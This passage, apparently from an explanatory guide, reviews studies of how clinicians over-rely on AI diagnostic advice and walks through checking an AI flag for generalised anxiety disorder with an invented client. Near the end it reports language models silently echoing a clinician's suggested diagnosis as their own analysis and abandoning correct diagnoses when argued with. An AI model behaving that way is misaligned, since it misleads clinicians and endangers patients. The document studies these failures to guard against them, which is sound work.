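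| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All types together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Wrong advice significantly lowered the average score, from 0.357 to 0.299 across all types of explanation. The four facts were the only type with a score significantly below unaided work, at 0.262. Jacobs and colleagues don't report a significant difference between that score and the 0.298 for wrong advice with no explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but only weak evidence that the four facts lowered scores further. Right advice did not significantly improve scores with any explanation.

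The clinicians also failed to follow many correct recommendations. Following a correct recommendation scored 1, and the average score was 0.384, so clinicians can have followed one in at most 38% of the scored choices. Following every recommendation, right or wrong, would have given an average of 0.667. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning agreed with the recommendations only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. Greater familiarity also went with slightly lower accuracy and slightly higher confidence.

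Choosing a drug is a different task from diagnosing a disorder. McCradden (2021), in *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter about the experiment, points out that the right antidepressant depends partly on which side effects the patient will tolerate and what they can afford. A clinician who departs from the experts' favourite may therefore have a good reason. She argues that accuracy in diagnosis simply means detecting whether the condition is present. That is less simple for GAD, because two clinicians often disagree about whether a client has it. An experiment on GAD would therefore need cases that clearly fail a criterion, such as a client who has worried for only four months.

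### A heat map that exposed the mistake

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice when an explanation exposed a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the same three causes of respiratory failure as in their later experiment on withheld predictions. Each clinician judged some cases with a reasonably accurate model and others with one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which coloured the areas of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

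Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps seemed to recover about 2.3 of the points lost with the biased models, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped moderately, made no difference or done slight harm.

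The heat maps did show that the AI was relying on the wrong features. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one in which the coloured areas lie outside the lungs, on features such as bone density that reveal a patient's age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who did not have it. Similarly, a bar chart that attributes a GAD flag mostly to GP visits would help only a therapist who stopped to ask what those visits have to do with worry.

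### Recent evidence, mostly from language models

Both experiments used simulated advice or older kinds of model. Language models produce whole arguments, which can mislead physicians even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

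Physicians whose advice contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those whose advice had none, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no comparison group without access to AI advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice on the same cases. It also had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

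A second study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), examined the evidence shown with an answer. In it, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their mistakes but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

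The citations seemed to work in both directions:

| Situation | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on supportive sources was sensible on average, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters found a supportive source, and on 66% of the others. It failed when a source appeared to support a wrong answer. Only 48 decisions fall in the bottom row, however, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that a source supported it. Every physician saw the sources, so the study also can't show whether they would have done better or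 worse with the answer alone.

The only experiment here on a DSM diagnosis concerns autism. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to be more confident with the system, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Their confidence did not vary with the system's accuracy, so it would not have helped them decide which suggestions to reject.

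Xuhai Xu and colleagues (2026) compared skin diagnosis with a bare AI prediction and its confidence, similar images, heat maps, or reasons written by a language model, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Digital Health Insights reports that clinicians improved by 17.7% with the written reasons and 25.8% with the bare prediction, but the difference was not significant. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that lay people in the same research were more easily misled by the written reasons than experienced physicians were. It concludes from the wider literature that nearly every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

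Recent meta-analyses mostly address the broader question of whether clinicians do better with a language model than without one. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found an average benefit on several diagnostic measures, with large differences between studies and a substantial risk of bias. One of them, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found that clinicians working with AI did not always outperform AI alone. AI could produce this average benefit even if its explanations did nothing to help clinicians spot its errors.

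### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

One likely cause is anchoring, the pull that an early piece of information exerts on later judgement. Researchers often measure it as the weight of advice:

weight = (final judgement − first judgement) / (AI estimate − first judgement)

Suppose the invented client's therapist first puts the chance of GAD at 30%, then sees the system's 78% and settles on 54%. She has moved halfway, so the weight is 24/48, or 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that moving halfway is generally rational if the advice is well meant and independent of the first judgement. The 78% isn't independent if it comes mostly from a GAD-7 score that the therapist has already considered.

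Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Overall accuracy improved with AI, but experts abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%.

Time pressure may make wrong AI advice more harmful. When the pathology experts had to hurry, they relied more on the AI and made larger errors, though they did not abandon correct judgements more often. Cenacchi and colleagues cite research in which physicians under mental load were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice. Both findings could hold, because a rushed therapist might accept a flag that fits her first impression and dismiss one that doesn't, without reading the explanation in either case.

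A good record also makes an AI system's later mistakes harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience made the drop smaller but didn't prevent it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered radiography students' accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 4.8 points for participants overall.

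Fluent prose may also be a cause, since a confident paragraph can make a weak conclusion sound well founded. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no studies that tested this directly. The nearest evidence is a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, which Bokov and colleagues cite. Explanations written by a language model increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors. That study doesn't separate the effect of fluent wording from the effect of being given any reason at all.

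Some explanations can't reveal the error however carefully a clinician reads them. Jacobs and colleagues' feature-based explanations listed four facts about the patient, and those facts can be true even when the recommended drug is a poor choice. The invented client's rationale is accurate but one-sided. It leaves out when her worry began, so more time or better training would not help a therapist find the mistake. The heat maps, by contrast, did contain the evidence, but clinicians needed to recognize what it meant.

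### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most familiar proposal is for clinicians to write down their own judgement before they see the flag. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American physicians and a customized GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on written cases, not significantly different from the 82% scored by those who answered first. Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored with conventional resources. The group that saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

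These results don't refute the proposal, because the trial wasn't designed to test wrong advice. If the AI is usually right, being influenced by it improves the average score. Chanda and colleagues provide a stronger reason for doubt. Their physicians all recorded an answer first, but still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where the AI disagreed and was wrong. They might have done so more often without answering first, but the study had no comparison group to test that.

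A separate judgement is useful only if the clinician doesn't share it with the system. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list then included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI analysed the case first, even though the researchers had instructed it to assess the case independently. A therapist who types "I think this is GAD" before asking for a flag may therefore get one that just repeats her opinion.

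Showing contrary evidence has less direct support. Everett and colleagues' system displayed a table listing each possible diagnosis, whether the physician, the AI or both had suggested it, and brief notes on the evidence for and against it. Both groups scored well, which is encouraging, but the researchers did not test the system without the table. Even with the table, some revisions made answers worse. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after they consulted the AI.

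There is better evidence for warnings about the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

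The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the benchmark figure and how much from the traffic light. The inserted errors may also have been unusually easy to detect, because the rating models had not made them. As with an ensemble, models that share a mistake could all rate it as accurate. The traffic light also gives no reason for its rating, so a therapist who sees red knows to check something but not what to check.

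Another approach is to leave out the recommendation and show the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, calls this evaluative AI and groups it with other methods that make people consider the evidence for themselves. No experiment with clinicians seems to have tested it on psychiatric diagnosis. The antidepressant study suggests that listing alternatives beneath a recommendation isn't enough. Clinicians in that study always saw five options, and a wrong top option lowered their scores even though the other four were reasonable. A fair test for GAD would give GAD and adjustment disorder equal prominence and recommend neither.

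### Whether the experiments are too pessimistic

Written cases are a limited test of explanations because clinicians can't ask the patient another question, which may be their best way to check a flag. In practice, a therapist who doubts a flag can ask the client when the worry began. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is closer to practice because physicians received AI suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient. It still reports a signal of overreliance, so being able to ask more questions may not be enough to prevent it.

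Experiments with written cases could also overestimate how well clinicians reject wrong flags. Participants know they are being tested, have no patients waiting, and often have good reason to suspect that some of the advice is wrong. A therapist who has seen 30 sensible flags in a row has less reason to examine the next one. The first ten mammograms simulated this situation.

The objection to the formats is more persuasive, because a heat map marks a place without explaining why it matters, and four highlighted facts don't amount to an argument. In the antidepressant study, the prescribing rules connected the patient's facts to the choice of drug, and clinicians given wrong advice with those rules had the highest average of the four groups, 0.327. That was not significantly below the average for unaided work, but each clinician saw so few wrong recommendations that the study could have missed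 a real loss. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, also cites a clinician study in which explanations did help, improving a combined measure of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Other favourable evidence is weaker than it first appears. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance with explainable AI, and that trust rose in 24 of 33 assessments. But many of the studies compared clinicians before and after they saw the AI's output, so the prediction alone could have produced the gain. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* separated the effects of prediction and explanation by having clinicians estimate gestational age unaided, then with a prediction, and then with an explanation as well. Adding the explanation did not significantly change their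 average reliance or trust. Those who found it helpful did become more varied in their confidence, as they would if they were using it to decide which estimates to believe.

The format most likely to help with GAD has therefore not been fairly tested. Researchers could show some therapists the invented client's flag with the usual rationale, which quotes "I can't switch off about the job", and show others the same flag with "Against GAD: four months, one worry". They would also need to include clients who meet all the criteria, to check that the second format doesn't make therapists reject correct flags too. If 40% of therapists rejected the wrong flag with the usual rationale and 55% did with the new format, an experiment would need about 170 therapists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The language-model trials described above each had between 44 and 72 participants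 in total.

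## How a therapist can check a flag with the client

Most clinicians in those experiments had only a written case, whereas a therapist can ask the client. The check below draws on the diagnostic criteria and on *Generalised anxiety disorder and panic disorder in adults* (2011), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

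| Step | What the explanation should supply | What only the interview can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Form a first view | Nothing yet | The client's own account |
| 2. Check the inputs | Each input, with its date and source | Whether it is right, and what the client meant |
| 3. Go through the criteria | Evidence for and against each, and what nobody assessed | The missing answers |
| 4. Compare rival conditions | Other conditions that fit the same facts | What came first, and what sets off the symptoms |
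| 5. Ask the questions that separate them | The facts that would change the result most | Those facts |
| 6. Refer for medical tests | Tests on record, with dates and results | Current symptoms, caffeine, alcohol and medication |
| 7. Decide, record the reason, set a review date | The tool's version, and a place to disagree with it | How much the client is suffering, and what help she wants |

### The first view and the inputs

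Before opening the flag, the therapist writes a line about what seems to be wrong. For the invented client, it might be "anxious about her job, sleeping badly, cause unclear". Experiments haven't settled whether making a judgment before seeing the flag prevents mistakes, but the note lets the therapist check later whether the flag changed their view. The note has to stay out of the AI system, which might repeat it.

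The therapist then goes through the inputs with the client, because a correct input can still be misleading. The client confirms the five GP visits, but four were for a shoulder injury. At the fifth she mentioned palpitations, and the GP ordered blood tests she never had. NICE advises clinicians to consider GAD in frequent attenders who have a chronic physical illness, who have no physical health problem but seek reassurance about bodily symptoms, or who repeatedly worry about many different issues. None of these clearly describes her. In the logistic regression used earlier, an average number of visits would lower her output only from 0.78 to 0.72, so the flag doesn't depend on the visits.

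Her GAD-7 answers matter more. She answered "nearly every day" to the question about worrying too much about different things, but she meant different things that could go wrong at work. If she had answered "not at all", her total would have been 10 instead of 13, and the output would have been 0.66.

### Going through the criteria

NICE recommends starting with the two key symptoms, excessive worry about a number of things and difficulty controlling the worry. If the client has both, the clinician asks about the six associated symptoms, and then about duration, distress, impairment and any earlier anxiety or mood disorder. It makes sense for a therapist checking a flag to ask about duration sooner, since a short duration can rule out a DSM diagnosis.

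Clinicians may not work through the criteria unless something prompts them to. The doctors in the study by Boberg and colleagues were not explicitly told to apply the criteria systematically. The researchers suspect that many doctors fixed on a striking symptom and gave too little weight to the one that decided the diagnosis. They saw this mainly in the schizophrenia cases, but a remark like "I can't switch off about the job" could have the same effect on a therapist.

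For the invented client, the interview fills most of the gaps:

| DSM criterion | What she tells the therapist | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A. Excessive worry about several things for six months | Worry since June, when her employer announced job cuts. She worries about the mortgage only because she might lose her job | Not met |
| B. Hard to control | She tries to put it aside in the evenings and can't | Met |
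| C. Three of six symptoms | Poor sleep, irritability and tense shoulders, all since June | Not met: three symptoms, but for only four months |
| D. Distress or impairment | She still does her job, but has stopped seeing friends | Met |
| E. No physical cause | Four coffees a day, no medication, no blood test | Unknown |
| F. No better explanation | No long spell of low mood and no panic attacks. Adjustment disorder is possible | Unknown |

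### What structured interviews add

A structured diagnostic interview takes the clinician through the criteria in a set order, and trained interviewers can use one very consistently. In *A randomized controlled trial of a 14-day mindfulness ecological momentary intervention (MEMI)*, a second assessor rated 45 recorded interviews without knowing the first assessor's ratings, and the two agreed perfectly on GAD (kappa = 1.00). But both assessors judged the same recordings. In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, so the patient could also give them different answers, and kappa for GAD was 0.20.

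Different structured interviews can also disagree. *Persian Translation and Cultural Adaptation of Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview* compared a short interview, the MINI, with the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 (SCID) in 170 patients, and kappa for GAD was only 0.44. *Clinical reappraisal of the composite international diagnostic interview version 3.3*, a study from Qatar, compared the SCID with an interview designed for population surveys. The two gave fairly similar estimates of how many people had ever had GAD (2.8% by the survey interview and 3.6% by the SCID), but the survey interview identified only 22% of the people whom the SCID identified. These figures imply that about seven in ten of the survey interview's GAD cases were not cases according to the SCID.

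A structured interview therefore helps clinicians cover every question but does little to settle disagreements about the answers. Giving clinicians someone else's finished assessment may achieve even less. The closest parallel to an AI flag is the Development and Well-Being Assessment, a standardized assessment for children and young people. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarizes mental health research, earlier trials found that it brought clinicians' diagnoses closer to its own, which doesn't mean they became more accurate. Sayal, Wyatt and colleagues then tested it in British services for young people with emotional difficulties. They found no effect on diagnosis or clinical outcomes and concluded that services should not use it in this way. They had encouraged clinicians to read the reports but did not record how many did. An explanation panel could also fail if clinicians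 don't read it.

### Questions that separate the rival conditions

The most useful questions are those that people with different conditions would tend to answer differently:

- "Were you like this last Christmas?" A landmark is easier to remember than "six months ago", and the question doesn't reveal which answer would support GAD.
- "If your job were safe tomorrow, what would you worry about?" A person with GAD will usually have other worries, whereas someone with an adjustment disorder is more likely to expect relief.
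- "Have you lost interest in things you enjoy? Did that start before the worry or after it?" The answers help to distinguish depression from GAD.
- "Do the palpitations start suddenly, and do you dread the next ones?" A yes suggests panic disorder, though an abnormal heart rhythm can also start suddenly.

The invented client was well last Christmas and can't remember an earlier period of constant worry. She thinks she would sleep if her job were safe. She still enjoys her garden, and her palpitations build slowly, sometimes when she is calm.

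Another client's answers might support two diagnoses. In that case, NICE advises treating the primary disorder first, meaning the one that is more severe and whose treatment is more likely to improve overall functioning. The therapist also has to ask about suicidal thoughts, whichever diagnosis looks likely.

Her palpitations need a medical check whatever the therapist concludes about her worry. NICE tells clinicians to consider how other medical conditions and substance misuse might have affected a person's anxiety, and Patient.info also urges caution about confounding factors. A GP can arrange a thyroid test and a heart tracing. If she had fainted, or had chest pain or breathlessness with the palpitations, she would need urgent medical care. The referral letter should describe the symptoms and leave out "probable GAD", because the GP may then assume that anxiety explains the palpitations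 if that phrase is included.

### The outcome for the invented client

She does not meet the DSM criteria for GAD, because four months is too short and her worry has a single source. She does not fit the looser ICD-11 definition either, which requires anxiety about several everyday events or about nothing in particular. The system detected real anxiety, but its flag does not establish GAD. An adjustment disorder fits better, unless the medical tests reveal another cause.

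The probability of 0.78 no longer helps the therapist, who now needs to know whether the client has dated the start of her worry correctly. Adjusting the base rate would not answer that. If she had said that she had worried about money, health and her family since her twenties, the same flag could have been right.

The therapist might write: "AI flag for GAD reviewed 14 October. Anxiety confirmed. GAD criteria not met: four months, one stressor. Adjustment disorder likely, provisional until GP has checked thyroid and heart. Review 9 December, or sooner if results arrive or she gets worse." If the note said only "rejected", a reader could not tell whether the client was anxious without having GAD or not anxious at all.

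By the December review, the worry will have lasted six months. If it has spread to other parts of her life, the therapist should reconsider GAD. If her job is safe and the worry has faded, adjustment disorder becomes more likely. NICE lists symptoms lasting less than six months, mild distress and no history of anxiety among the factors that favour education and active monitoring (tracking symptoms and functioning before starting treatment). Her distress is not mild, so the therapist can start helping her with sleep and the threat to her job straight away.

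### A sample explanation panel

The panel below could have led the therapist to the same questions. It is a proposal, not a tested design.

| Line | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Suggestion | Assess for anxiety. This is not a diagnosis. |
| Estimate | Of 100 clients here with a result like this, about 43 have GAD, assuming that 5% of all clients here do. |
| Inputs used | GAD-7 of 13 (3 October), poor sleep, palpitations, five GP visits, no depression diagnosis |
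| Inputs missing | Date of onset, number of worries, thyroid result |
| Remark for GAD | "I can't switch off about the job" (play recording) |
| Remark against GAD | "I wasn't like this before the summer" (play recording) |
| Also consider | Adjustment disorder: job under threat for about four months |
| Physical causes | Thyroid never tested. Caffeine and medication not recorded. |
| Not assessed | Other or earlier worries, low mood, panic attacks, effect on daily life |
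| Ask first | When did this start? What else do you worry about? |

The screen would have to make clear that the two remarks come from a separate search of the transcript and had no effect on the estimate. The panel opens only after the therapist has recorded an initial opinion. Naming adjustment disorder gives the therapist a comparison, but could also make her too ready to accept that diagnosis.

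Researchers seldom test designs like this with users. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which fewer than 1% of papers on explainable or interpretable AI included a study with people.

### Why asking a language model again is not an independent check

A therapist who is still unsure might paste the case into a chatbot, add "I think this is an adjustment disorder", and ask for a second opinion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such additions, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model analysed the cases with and without a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. The researchers instructed the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

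When the list contained the right diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often, on average, than when they worked alone. When the researchers removed the right diagnosis and substituted poor next steps, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 points less often. The drop varied greatly between models. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting showed no drop.

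Some of the improvement probably came from copying, since the right answer was on the list. Lopez and colleagues call this silent echoing, because the models presented the clinician's ideas as their own analysis. A therapist who suggests "adjustment disorder" to a chatbot and gets it back therefore can't tell whether the model reached that conclusion independently or repeated the suggestion.

Arguing with the model doesn't solve the problem. In a further test, researchers argued for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen the right one. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis 100% of the time when it had been wrong and 97% of the time when it had been right, so its agreement was almost worthless as evidence. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 did so about 27% and 6% of the time. Its agreement was better evidence, but it also kept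 most of its wrong diagnoses when the researchers argued for the right ones.

Newer models may be harder to sway, and hospital cases with a known final diagnosis differ from a therapy session. But even a model unaffected by the therapist's opinion would be working from the same transcript, including any leading questions. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before sharing one's own. The therapist can still judge first, as long as the model doesn't see the therapist's note. Lopez and colleagues also tried telling the models that the clinician was not confident. In the three models tested, the right diagnosis then appeared at least about as often as when the models worked alone, even with the misleading list.

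A safer request is "List everything she said about when the worry began." The therapist can check the list against the recording and doesn't have to trust the model's opinion about the diagnosis.

### Telling the client about the flag

The client has to consent before the analysis. She needs to know what the tool reads, who will see the result, and whether she can refuse the analysis and still have therapy. Some laws already require notice and consent. Pendse and colleagues describe informed consent in mental health care as a continuing dialogue about needs and boundaries, so one signature at the first appointment isn't enough.

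Their paper, which is about people who turn to chatbots for support, cites research suggesting that people in acute distress more readily accept new information as fact and act on it, particularly if it seems to come from an authority. A client could easily take "78% GAD" that way. The therapist might instead say, "The program we talked about flagged anxiety as something to look at. It can't identify the cause, so I'd like to check some details with you."

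It seems best for the therapist to ask the client when her worry began before mentioning GAD, because a client who hears the label first may search her memory for earlier worries that fit it. The therapist can tell her about the flag later in the same session, so that she doesn't first learn of it from her file.

Hearing a diagnosis can be a relief, and NICE recommends communicating a diagnosis of GAD early so that the person can understand it and start treatment. That reasoning applies to a clinician's diagnosis, not to an unchecked flag. If the invented client heard "probable GAD", she might start to see a reaction to a bad summer as a lasting disorder, or blame her palpitations on anxiety and miss the blood test again. Some clients may also ask a chatbot to confirm the label. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews with people who used chatbots to validate psychiatric diagnoses, and a question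 that already contains "GAD" could steer the answer. There seems to be little research on how clients respond to AI flags.

The client can also correct the record, as this one did about her GP visits and her GAD-7 answer. The therapist can read her the main inputs and quotations and ask what is wrong or missing. Her corrections should appear beside the original flag, with the date and the therapist's conclusion. If "probable GAD" stays in the file unchanged, the next clinician may take it for a diagnosis, and a developer may use it to train another model. Privacy laws in the United States and the EU generally let clients request corrections, but a clinic doesn't have to accept every request.

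### Limited time and therapists who cannot diagnose

The full check could take most of a session. If time is short, the therapist can start with three questions: when did this start, what else do you worry about, and has a doctor checked the physical symptoms? In a service like the primary care clinics that first tested the GAD-7, answers to the first question alone would rule out a current DSM diagnosis of GAD for about a third of the people flagged, though they may still need help.

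At a 5% base rate, the GAD-7 flags about 216 of every 1,000 people screened, so a ten-minute check with each person flagged would take 36 hours in total. A service that can't spare that time should use a stricter cut-off or screen fewer people, so that unchecked flags don't accumulate in clients' files.

Some therapists and counsellors are not allowed to diagnose mental disorders under the rules where they work, and an AI flag doesn't change that. They can still check the system's inputs, ask about onset and other worries, and refer the client to a GP. In their notes, they should record observations, such as "worry about her job since June, palpitations not yet investigated", and refer the question of diagnosis to someone qualified to answer it.

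That referral may add expense and delay treatment. In a 2011 research recommendation, NICE judged that an assessment by a mental health professional was likely to be more accurate than one by a paraprofessional, but also more expensive and potentially much slower to lead to treatment. It called for a randomized trial to compare the two. The client in this example doesn't have to wait for the diagnosis before seeing her GP or getting help with her sleep.
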